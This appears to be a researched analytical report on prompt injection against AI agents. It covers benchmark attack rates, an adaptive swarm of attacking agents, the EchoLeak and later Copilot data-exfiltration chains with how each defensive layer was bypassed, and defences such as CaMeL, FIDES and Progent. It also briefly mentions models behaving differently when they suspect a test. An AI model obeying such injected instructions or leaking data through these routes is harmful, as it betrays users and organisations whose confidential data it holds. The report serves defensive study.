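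Most of the collection, however, comes from attacks that beat weaker models. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had beaten Opus 4.5, compared with 344 that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those 44 were by far the most dangerous, working between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A new model that was vulnerable to half of the 44 and no other attacks would still score only 0.8%.

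Gray Swan also shared attacks with the developers whose models they had beaten, to support research on robustness. If a developer trained on those attacks, part of any later gain might come from recognising their text. One template accounts for 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so learning to ignore that template alone would stop more than 2% of the collection. Even without such training, replaying the collection is only a static test.

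### How success accumulates over repeated attempts

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after one hundred. Rival models did worse, with Gemini 3 Pro at 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0% (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). Willison objected that even against the best model compared, about one attack in twenty succeeded, as did one in three attackers who could try ten times.

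As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the reported rates are lower than they would be if each attempt were independent and had the same chance p of success. With p at 4.7%, the formula for k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, gives about 38% within ten attempts, which is slightly too high, and 99% within a hundred, which is far too high.

The likely explanation is again that some test cases are easier than others. If case i has a chance pᵢ of being broken on each attempt, the expected share of cases broken within k attempts is 1 minus the average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. For any k above 1, this is lower than the simple formula gives for the same average chance, unless all the pᵢ are equal. The easy cases are broken in the first few attempts, and progress slows because the remaining cases are harder than average. Differences between attacks would not cause this slowdown if each attempt used an attack drawn at random from the same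 pool.

The reported figures fit well with a simple statistical model in which each attack attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the rest.

| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | Same chance in every case | 7.5% in 63% of cases, zero in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The model's two parameters come from the first and last rows, so only the middle row tests it, and other mixtures would fit about as well. Some of the "zero" cases may have a chance too small to show up in a hundred attempts. A new kind of attack could also succeed on cases where every attack in this pool failed.

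The average over all cases is a poor predictor of any particular one. In this model, thirty attempts would succeed about 90% of the time in the vulnerable group and never in the other. An operator usually cannot tell which group its application belongs to, but an attacker who can try several applications will find out which are vulnerable.

### Which test the Claude figures come from

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) misattributes these figures to Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacking program, working against coding agents. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, uses one, ten and one hundred attempts for a different test, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The benchmark consists of attacks that Gray Swan chose from an earlier competition because they had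 worked on several models.

Anthropic reports much lower success rates for Shade. Against Opus 4.5 as a coding agent with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% within 200 attempts. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. Attributing the 63.0% rate to Shade makes adaptive attacks on a coding agent look several times more successful than they were, and obscures the fact that a fixed pool of strong attacks was enough to reach that rate.

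It is unclear whether the 63.0% covers only indirect injection. Anthropic charts the benchmark twice, once for indirect injection alone and once with direct injection and jailbreaks added, which raised the rates. Willison and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* both describe the figures as prompt injection without saying which chart they come from. The arithmetic is correct either way, but comparing the figure with results from a purely indirect test may not be valid.

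The Shade results also depend heavily on the setting. When Opus 4.5 operated a computer screen, Shade never succeeded with extended thinking on, but succeeded in 28.6% of cases within 200 attempts with extended thinking off. VentureBeat reports that the next model, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts as a coding agent, but that in a graphical interface with extended thinking on, the success rate was 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

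The screen tests were probably small. Every rate that Anthropic gives for 200 attempts in that setting is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests fourteen scenarios. If no attack succeeded in fourteen scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes Shade tests on 85 recorded agent sessions, cautions that Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude models. The attacker may therefore find weaknesses more easily in Claude than in other developers' models, which could skew comparisons between developers.

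### The latest Claude results

According to TechFeed, a news aggregator, Claude models had nearly saturated the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, and a new one with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks has replaced it. Claude Opus 5's rate of 2.0% within fifteen attempts comes from this new benchmark. Schneier gives its rate for a single attempt as 0.2%, and the earlier Opus 4.8's rates as 0.5% for a single attempt and 5.5% within fifteen. Two per cent of 28 scenarios is about half a scenario, so the 2.0% is presumably an average over many draws of fifteen attacks. The 63.0% rate at one hundred attempts comes from a different benchmark and a much longer series of attempts, so the difference between it and the 2.0% does not measure how much Claude improved.

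The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser test scenarios. This is much better evidence than zero successes out of fourteen, although a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% could still produce this result.

Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. Compared with other recent Claude models, both more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic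 says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Injection tests could have the same problem if a model is more careful when it suspects a test.

### A swarm of sixteen attacking agents

Kurakin and colleagues built new scenarios and a stronger attacker to test whether known attacks' low success rates meant that developers had solved prompt injection.

Gemini generated 249 tools for the 100 scenarios, in 53 domains such as tutoring, banking and home lighting. Each scenario pairs a user's task with a single harmless tool call, chosen at random from another domain. The injection is in the result of the last tool call that the user's task requires, so the agent only has to report back to the user. Any tool call from the unrelated domain is a failure to follow the user's instructions.

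The attacker is a swarm of sixteen AI agents that work in parallel in eight teams of two. Each agent can test up to twenty candidate injections, for a maximum of 320 queries per scenario.

1. Each team receives a strategy from a database of approaches that worked in earlier runs against an older Gemini model. An agent may depart from its team's strategy.
2. An agent writes a candidate injection and tests it. The test returns the defending model's tool calls and a score, with 0.4 points for calling the right tool and up to 0.6 for the right arguments.
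3. Agents post notes for their teammates, read summaries of the other teams' notes, and consult rankings of the best candidates so far.
4. The search ends when any agent succeeds or when all of them have used up their queries.

The researchers report resistance, the share of scenarios in which no attempt succeeds. It equals 100% minus the attack success rate for the same number of queries. In the table, all sixteen attacking agents use the same Gemini model and have no access to the defending model's reasoning.

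| Defending model | Resistance at 150 queries, Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Resistance at 150 queries, Gemini 4 Argon attacking | Resistance at 320 queries, Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
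| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash score well on general benchmarks, but at the full budget each resisted in one scenario out of 100. Gemini 4 Argon did far better than any other defender but still failed in 34 of the 100.

The swarm broke 13 of Argon's scenarios in the first 150 queries and 21 more in the remaining 170, so its pace increased. With random draws from a fixed pool of attacks, progress slows on average because the easiest scenarios break first, as in the Opus 4.5 figures, whereas an attacker that learns from its failures can speed up. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the increase, but they give no reason to expect that Argon's failures would have levelled off soon after 320 queries.

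### What harmless goals measure

The swarm's goals are harmless, so a model cannot pass by refusing whatever looks dangerous. A model that refused only dangerous-looking requests would count as resistant on a benchmark whose goals are all harmful, such as stealing files, even if it obeyed the attacker in everything else. The swarm test therefore measures whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, separately from its knowledge of security.

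Anthropic's results for Opus 5.5 also suggest that refusing malicious requests and resisting injection are separate abilities. As an agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated, but it matched or beat Opus 5 at resisting injection.

Kurakin and colleagues argue that harmless tool calls can matter in practice because an attacker may combine them. Listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine administrative steps, but together they make a ransomware attack, in which the attacker demands payment for restoring the files. The study did not test such chains, since each scenario required one tool call. A chain would require the injection to succeed several times or control several steps.

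A model that refuses dangerous actions protects its user, even if it refuses because the actions are dangerous and not because the user didn't request them. Argon's 34% failure rate therefore doesn't estimate how often an attacker could make it leak a password, and may well be higher than the rate for openly harmful goals. However, the goals in this test were unrelated to the user's task, so they should be easier to notice than the competition's goals, which fitted the agent's current work.

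### Stronger attackers and attackers that learn

The results depended on which model carried out the attack. Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash each attacked Argon with 150 queries per scenario, and none of them succeeded. Argon, used as the attacker in the same test, succeeded in 13 scenarios. A developer who tested with only the Gemini models would have measured 100% resistance and might have declared the problem solved.

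Argon was also the strongest attacker against every other model, so its success did not depend on attacking a copy of itself. Kurakin and colleagues found that its agents checked the rankings more often than other models' agents once the prepared strategies had failed, and so converged sooner on promising candidates. Argon's agents were also better at making the unrelated tool call seem necessary for the user's task, and they found wording that aroused less suspicion.

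The open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also had some success as attackers, each breaking about 3% of Argon's scenarios within 150 queries. No company can withdraw these models from an attacker who has already downloaded them. Differences of a few percentage points deserve little weight because the study's tables are slightly inconsistent. Gemini 3.6 Flash's resistance to Gemini 3.8 Flash is 11% in one table and 17% in another.

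The researchers compared the results of their five attacker models with the models' scores on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software vulnerabilities. Argon scored 87.4% and the others between 22.3% and 54.4%. The comparison is consistent with the idea that models better at other kinds of hacking are also better at injection, but five models is a small sample, and much of the pattern depends on Argon.

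Access to the defending model's reasoning also helped the attacker. Gemini 3.8 Flash never beat Argon when the reasoning was hidden, but it broke 8% of the scenarios within 150 queries when it could read the reasoning.

Learning between scenarios had the largest effect. The main results came from runs with a frozen strategy database, so the swarm could not carry discoveries from one scenario to the next. In a separate experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the defender, the researchers compared three arrangements.

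| Attacking model | Empty database, frozen | Prepared database, frozen | Empty database, updated after each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 34% | 5% |

Prepared strategies helped the weaker attacker considerably but made almost no difference to Argon. When the database grew during the test, the defender's resistance to Argon at 150 queries fell from 35% to 5%. The attacker started with no strategies, yet did far better than an attacker with a prepared but fixed set, presumably because the new strategies came from successes against this particular defender.

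The headline figures may therefore overstate the defenders' resistance. Kurakin and colleagues did not report the same comparison with Argon defending, where successful attacks are rarer and the database would grow more slowly. A defender that fails fairly often becomes less resistant as the attacker gains experience, and a test of 100 scenarios gives an attacker less experience than months of attacks on a widely used product would.

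### From bare models to deployed products

All the Gemini models in the main experiments ran without safety classifiers or the defences that Google places outside the model, so the 34% failure rate does not apply to a Google product. Google lists several such defences, including classifiers that look for injected content, the removal of suspicious links, and requests for the user's confirmation. Some of these might do little against the attacker's goals in the study. Removing a link does not prevent an agent from logging someone's vital signs, and a product may not ask for confirmation before such a minor action. The same defences could be much more effective against data theft.

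Anthropic reports that in its Chrome extension, individual attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Safeguards have helped less against persistent attacks. For Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, they lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. For the older Sonnet 4.5, with extended thinking on, the rate after 200 attempts was 85.7% without safeguards and 92.9% with them. The safeguards did not visibly help in that case, but the increase is not evidence that they did harm, because it amounts to a single scenario if the test had fourteen.

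The swarm also received feedback that an outsider would rarely get: a score and the defender's tool calls after every attempt, up to 320 times for the same task with the same tools. An attacker rehearsing on a copy of a company's assistant would not know exactly which tools the real one has, and repeated failures against the real one might alert the company. These obstacles matter less when the defender is an open-weight model, because the attacker can run the same model privately and read its reasoning. An organisation that hosts such a model has only the outside protections it adds itself, so the 1% resistance figures are closer to its real situation than Argon's figures are to Google's.

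Kurakin and colleagues conclude that training the model should not be the only defence, and their evidence supports this. It does not show how much the other layers add, because the main experiments never switched them on. Only a small test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios did so, with Gemini 3.6 Flash defending through Google's commercial interface and all its included protections active. GLM-5.3 agents broke six scenarios, or 7.5%, within 25 queries, while an existing open-source attack broke two. The protections did not stop every attack, even though the goals were openly harmful, the attacker was not the strongest available, and the query budget was less than a tenth of the full one. The test had no matching run with the protections switched off, so it does not show how many attacks they stopped.

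## EchoLeak, an injection that passed several layers of a deployed assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works across a company's email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make it leak confidential data. Copilot had several protections running outside the model at the time, unlike the models in Kurakin and colleagues' main tests. The researchers named the vulnerability EchoLeak, and it is recorded as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the case from public material without reproducing the attack.

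### How an outside email reached internal data

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats for passages relevant to a question, then adds them to the model's prompt. An outsider with no access to a company's Copilot can still email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email along with internal documents.

The researchers' email covered several routine workplace subjects, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it. When the employee asked about one of them, the model also followed the email's instructions and put sensitive information from its context into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, its request carried the information to the attacker's server. Security researchers call such an attack zero-click because the victim does not have to click anything,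 although the victim still has to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email.

According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had retrieved. What could leak therefore depended partly on what the employee had asked about. Ravia calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation makes the model use internal data without the user's consent. This is David C's confused deputy again, because the attacker uses an email to exploit Copilot's access to company files that the email itself can't access.

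### Report, repair and severity

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft reserved a CVE number for it on 9 April, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), and fully repaired it on its own servers in May, according to Reddy and Gujral. Customers remained exposed for about four months after Microsoft learned of the flaw. As far as Aim knew, customers' administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. Microsoft and Aim both disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June.

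Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) by the vulnerability database exploitDog, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. It states that Microsoft has fully mitigated the vulnerability and that customers need to do nothing, and it lists the vulnerability as not exploited. According to Ravia, Microsoft also confirmed that no customers were affected. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the evidence is mostly in Microsoft's logs. Victims would probably not have noticed an attack either, since the only visible sign might have been an image that failed to load.

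Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a lower score of 7.5. Both scores are based on an attack that is easy to carry out over a network and requires no account or user action. Microsoft's score is higher because it also includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a slight effect on data integrity.

### What each layer missed

The first layer was a detector meant to block injections before they reached the model. It was good at catching text that openly gives orders to an AI system, but the researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Ravia says this bypassed the detector easily, and he blames a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples might help, but the email resembled genuine business mail, as did the office memo that passed Protect AI's detector.

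The second layer was an output filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It recognised links in their usual form but missed some of the other forms allowed by Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format its answers. The display software still turned these into working links. The filter had the same gap for images. This was an ordinary programming error, and unlike the detector's problem, it can be fixed completely by having the filter and the display software interpret Markdown with the same code, so that neither recognises a link that the other misses.

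The third layer was a content security policy, a list that tells the browser where a page may load content from. Copilot's list allowed images from about thirty sources, mostly Microsoft services, and some entries covered every site under a domain. This blocked requests sent straight to an attacker's server, but not requests to a permitted service that would then fetch an outside address. The researchers first found such a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation. They then found one in Teams that didn't require this. The browser contacted only a Microsoft server, which the policy allowed, and that server passed the stolen information to the attacker.

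Ravia counts a fourth safeguard, Copilot's practice of naming the sources it has used. The email told its reader not to mention the email, and the model followed that instruction. A source list written by the model is a weak safeguard because an injection can influence what the model includes. Ordinary software could record every retrieved document without relying on the model.

### Why the layers did not multiply protection

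Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of attacks. The share that gets past all three is

P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed) × P(third misses | first and second missed).

If the failures are independent, each factor is 10% and the product is 0.1%, or one attack in a thousand. If every attack that passes the first layer also passes the other two, the product is 10%, and the second and third layers add no protection.

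A mixture of attackers can produce a result between these extremes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks come from someone who has studied all three layers, and every layer misses all 50. Each layer also misses 50 of the other 950 attacks, independently of the other layers. Tested separately, each layer still misses 100 of the 1,000 attacks, or 10%, as before. But about 50 attacks get past all three layers, whereas multiplying the three miss rates predicts one.

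The layers in this example can fail together without sharing any technical weakness, because one person designed those 50 attacks to pass all of them. Similarly, EchoLeak got past a classifier, a link filter and a browser rule, which work in quite different ways and failed for different reasons. That variety helps against attackers who have not studied the system, but it protects less against someone who looks for a way past each layer in turn.

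An attacker who can test the layers separately also needs far fewer attempts than multiplying their pass rates would imply. If there are three layers and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing a given one, this attacker needs an average of ten attempts per layer, or thirty in all. An attacker who must pass all three at once, and learns only whether the whole attack worked, needs an average of a thousand.

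Ravia describes a search of the first kind. Changing the form of the link got it past the filter, but the victim still had to click. An image needed no click, but the browser blocked the request. Sending the request through SharePoint got past the browser's block but required an invitation, and sending it through Teams did not. Each failure showed the researchers what to solve next. Their solutions also combined easily, because the detector examined the email, the filter examined the answer and the browser examined the destination of the request.

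The layers were still useful because an attacker had to get past all of them, so Microsoft could stop the attack by repairing any one. They also ruled out simple attacks, such as an openly worded command or an image on the attacker's own server. Ravia found the classifier easy to bypass but describes the search through Microsoft's permitted services as tedious. In this case, the rule enforced by ordinary software seems to have taken more work to bypass than the classifier.

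### Whether Microsoft repaired the class or the instance

Microsoft's advisory does not explain what was changed. Reddy and Gujral mention two changes but give no source for either. Microsoft began removing embedded images and the overlooked form of link from incoming external content, and it reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in certain contexts. The first change addresses the notation used in this attack. The second could address the whole class of attacks, but only where an organisation switches it on and accepts less complete answers.

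Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a post named after Ravia's article, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes these attacks to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Repairing one link filter or one Teams service closes only one way to send data out, so the combination remains.

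Later discoveries in Copilot support his view. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a chain that the security company Varonis had found in Copilot's enterprise search. In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click chains. They came from the research team that had found EchoLeak, which was by then part of Cato Networks.

| Chain | Disclosed | What the victim had to do | How the data left |
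|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | A Teams service fetched an image address |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Click a genuine Microsoft link | Bing's image search fetched an image address |
| ReLeak, images | December 2026 | Make an ordinary request to Copilot | Bing fetched an image address |
| ReLeak, documents | December 2026 | Make an ordinary request to Copilot | Microsoft's background software opened a link in a file Copilot had created |
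| ReLeak, code | December 2026 | Make an ordinary request to Copilot | Code that Copilot ran contacted an outside server |

SearchLeak combined instructions hidden in a link with a timing fault. The fault let the browser process an image while Copilot's answer was still arriving, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* places the fault in the software that removes unsafe formatting from answers. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates SearchLeak critical but scores it at only 6.5, partly because the attack required a click. Microsoft again reported a full fix and no exploitation.

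The ReLeak image chain most closely resembles EchoLeak. A business-like email got past the detector, the model put confidential information into an image address, and a trusted Microsoft service delivered it. Ravia had already listed Bing among the permitted image sources in 2025, so closing the Teams route left at least one other service that an attacker could use the same way.

The detector's weakness had also persisted. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes the researchers' finding that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one presented as a routine business requirement. The researchers made the attacker's action look necessary for the user's task, much as the injection that defeated Prompt Sandwiching had. Ravia's account shows that the browser rule was already in place, although TechRadar describes it as a later response to EchoLeak.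 As TechRadar says, the rule covers only the browser. Neither the document chain nor the code chain sent its data through the browser, so even a perfect list of permitted image sources would not have stopped them.

Both chains used abilities that EchoLeak had not needed. In the document chain, Microsoft's software could send the data out even after the conversation had ended, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. The code chain worked even though Microsoft's documentation said that the isolated environment where Copilot runs code blocked outgoing traffic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers had used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts. This makes the search easier to repeat each time Copilot gains a feature.

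The researchers reported the three ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code chain on 17 September, the document chain on 11 November and the image chain on 15 November. The last two fixes took roughly three months each, not much less than the four months for EchoLeak. Cato knew of no affected customers. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, and the image chain in particular supports that conclusion.

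Not every later flaw in Copilot repeats the pattern. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) record two more Microsoft advisories with the same title as EchoLeak's, with severity scores of 9.3 and 7.1, but their descriptions are too brief to show how similar the attacks were. Varonis found a one-click attack, Reprompt, on the consumer version of Copilot, and Microsoft had fixed the flaw by 14 January 2026. IT-Administrator's *Schwachstelle* reports that Copilot's safeguards applied only to the first request, so information they had filtered out could leak when Copilot repeated the action. Microsoft said business customers were not at risk.

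To defend against this whole class of attacks, Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot answer only from internal sources unless the user explicitly asks for outside content. An unsolicited email would then stay out of the prompt when an employee asked about an internal project. But an employee who wants to answer a client's email using the project plan needs both in the same prompt, and the client's email could contain the injection. For such tasks, the remaining protection has to come from policies that restrict what the assistant can do with the data after reading both.

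## Defences enforced outside the model and the attacks they do not cover

Several systems restrict what an assistant can do after it has read both untrusted and confidential text. The best known are CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), FIDES (Microsoft) and Progent (Shi et al.), none of which is designed to recognise injections.

### The shared design

In all three, ordinary software between the model and its tools allows or blocks each action. CaMeL and FIDES also divide the work between two models, which Willison proposed as the "dual LLM" pattern. The planner chooses the actions without reading untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or a summary. The software stores the value in a variable, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing the contents.

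Both systems also apply information-flow control, using two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rule that FIDES uses when it computes a result from two inputs a and b:

label(result) = label(a) ⊔ label(b)

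The symbol ⊔ denotes a join, which combines the restrictions on both inputs. Joining a trusted label with an untrusted one gives an untrusted label. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. A model's output takes the combined label of everything in its prompt, because nobody can reliably work out which parts influenced it.

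Before each action, the software compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if trusted data alone produced both the decision to act and the action's arguments. The second allows data to be sent in a message only if every recipient has permission to read that data. The check is deterministic, so the same labels always produce the same result, however persuasive the injected text is.

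### Paying an invoice with a planted account number

Suppose a user asks a banking assistant to pay the December bill, which is in a file. An attacker has changed the file to give the attacker's account number. AgentDojo's banking suite includes this task, and *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show how such an attack gets past a detector. The attacking program wrote the injection as an ordinary invoice, with no sentence that read like a command. The detector, PIGuard, passed it on unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

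Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL separates planning from reading. It would handle the invoice as follows:

1. The planner receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the bill. It writes a short Python program that reads the file, extracts the account number and the amount, and sends the payment.
2. An interpreter, the software that executes this program, opens the file and labels its contents untrusted.
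3. The quarantined model extracts the details. It returns the attacker's account number, because that is the number in the bill, and the number keeps the untrusted label.
4. The interpreter reaches the payment and checks where the recipient's account number came from. Because it came from an untrusted file, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the user to approve it.

If the bill had also told the assistant to change the user's password, the plan would have stayed the same, because the planner wrote it without seeing the bill. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. It does not prevent the account-number attack, which changes a value but not the plan. Only the label check in step 4 can stop that attack.

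The same check would also block payment of the supplier's genuine bill, because the correct account number comes from the same file and has the same label. The payment could go ahead if the user had typed the number or the bank kept a list of trusted payees, but this user relied on the file to identify the recipient.

The FIDES planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance. The software hides a tool result in a variable when showing it would make the conversation untrusted. The planner may read the variable, but the policy then bars it from consequential actions. The planner can also ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting, to decide whether to create a calendar entry. A policy can accept the answer because it gives the attacker at most one bit of influence. Costa and colleagues did not test this option,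 and it would not help with the invoice, since an account number is not a yes-or-no answer.

Progent uses a language model to read the user's request and write rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary software checks each call against these rules, without a quarantined model or labels, and the language model can revise the rules as results arrive. Developers can add Progent to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL requires them to rewrite the agent. But Progent does not track where an argument came from, so a rule that allowed payment to any account would presumably allow a payment to the attacker.

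### The adaptive evaluation of June 2026

Nasr and colleagues did not attack defences enforced outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues argued in June 2026 that confidence in these defences was premature, because most of the published results came from attacks fixed in advance. They ran an adaptive attack on one system, Progent. They did not test CaMeL, FIDES, RTBAS, Conseca, FORGE or the dual-LLM pattern, but compared them using published descriptions.

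The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that also wrote Progent's rules. The researchers took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites (banking, Slack and workspace) and paired them with every attack goal in that suite. They left out the travel suite because the model fell into very long loops there. Each case allowed one attempt, and they ran the whole study three times.

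The attacker could change only the wording of the injection. The researchers aimed it at Progent's rule writer, the only part of Progent that is a language model, which can widen the agent's permissions after reading a tool result. Their injection presented the harmful action as a harmless step that somebody had already authorised. They wrote a single template by hand and ran no automated search.

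| Suite | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent, standard attack | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5%, 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3%, 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2%, 27.1% |

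Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did not raise that average. Results for the two attacks differed by only a few cases. The banking suite has 72 cases (eight tasks times nine attack goals), so the rise from 1.9% to 3.7% is little more than one extra success per run. The fall on Slack is fewer than three successes out of 40. The workspace suite provides no evidence about Progent, because every injection there failed even without a defence.

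The low adaptive figure may also reflect a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the milder wording meant for the rule writer made the agent less likely to obey. They say the result is consistent with deterministic checks being harder to beat than detectors, but does not establish this. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on this kind of design, and the study has not been peer-reviewed. However, Progent's developers had reported similar results, with success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% when they attacked their own rule writer, using GPT-4o as the agent.

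Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL and other defences against an adaptive attacker, a language model that had six rounds to improve each injection. The attacker was not told which defence was running and was shown only how often each version succeeded. The table gives the share of cases in which the final injection worked and the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent's model | Attack success: no defence | Progent | CaMeL | Tasks completed: no defence | Progent | CaMeL |
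|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% |

No attack on CaMeL succeeded in the Slack suite or the banking suite, which includes the invoice task. The few successes were all in the travel suite, where AgentDojo's scoring is doubtful. In an earlier test, AgentDojo counted an attack on CaMeL as successful because the agent quoted a hotel review word for word.

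These results are considerably stronger evidence than the test on Qwen2.5-7B, but the attacker was still weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues assume, which has full knowledge of the defence. The Progent figures are probably also too low, because Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against one rule-writing model and measured them against another. Neither study tested CaMeL against a well-resourced attacker that had its policies and could look for an action they permit.

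### What the guarantee does not cover

CaMeL and FIDES provide a guarantee about actions. If the labels and the policy are correct, untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan or supply a value that the policy reserves for trusted sources.

The guarantee these defences offer does not cover false content in an answer. If a user asks for a summary of recent emails, the quarantined model has to read them, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that one email could make it return an empty summary. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude such attacks from its scope. When FIDES ran with its policies on, AgentDojo still counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues discounted all three after inspecting them by hand. They discounted such cases for reasons including that the attack altered text without changing the plan, or that the policy allowed the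 message. That is a fair way to test the guarantee, but a user who acts on a false summary could still come to harm. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

An attacker can also misuse an action that the policy permits. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, built an agent called Randori in LLMbda, their programming language for agents. Its planner can endorse an untrusted value in advance, which allows a trusted action to use it. If the planner endorses the account number in a bill, the agent can pay the genuine bill, but it can also pay a forged one. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack. CaMeL's developers had found the same weakness in their tests and placed it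 outside their threat model.

Very open requests make this worse. One banking task tells the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policy checks off, the planner, which never read the file, sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's author could choose among them. An injection succeeded that way in two runs.

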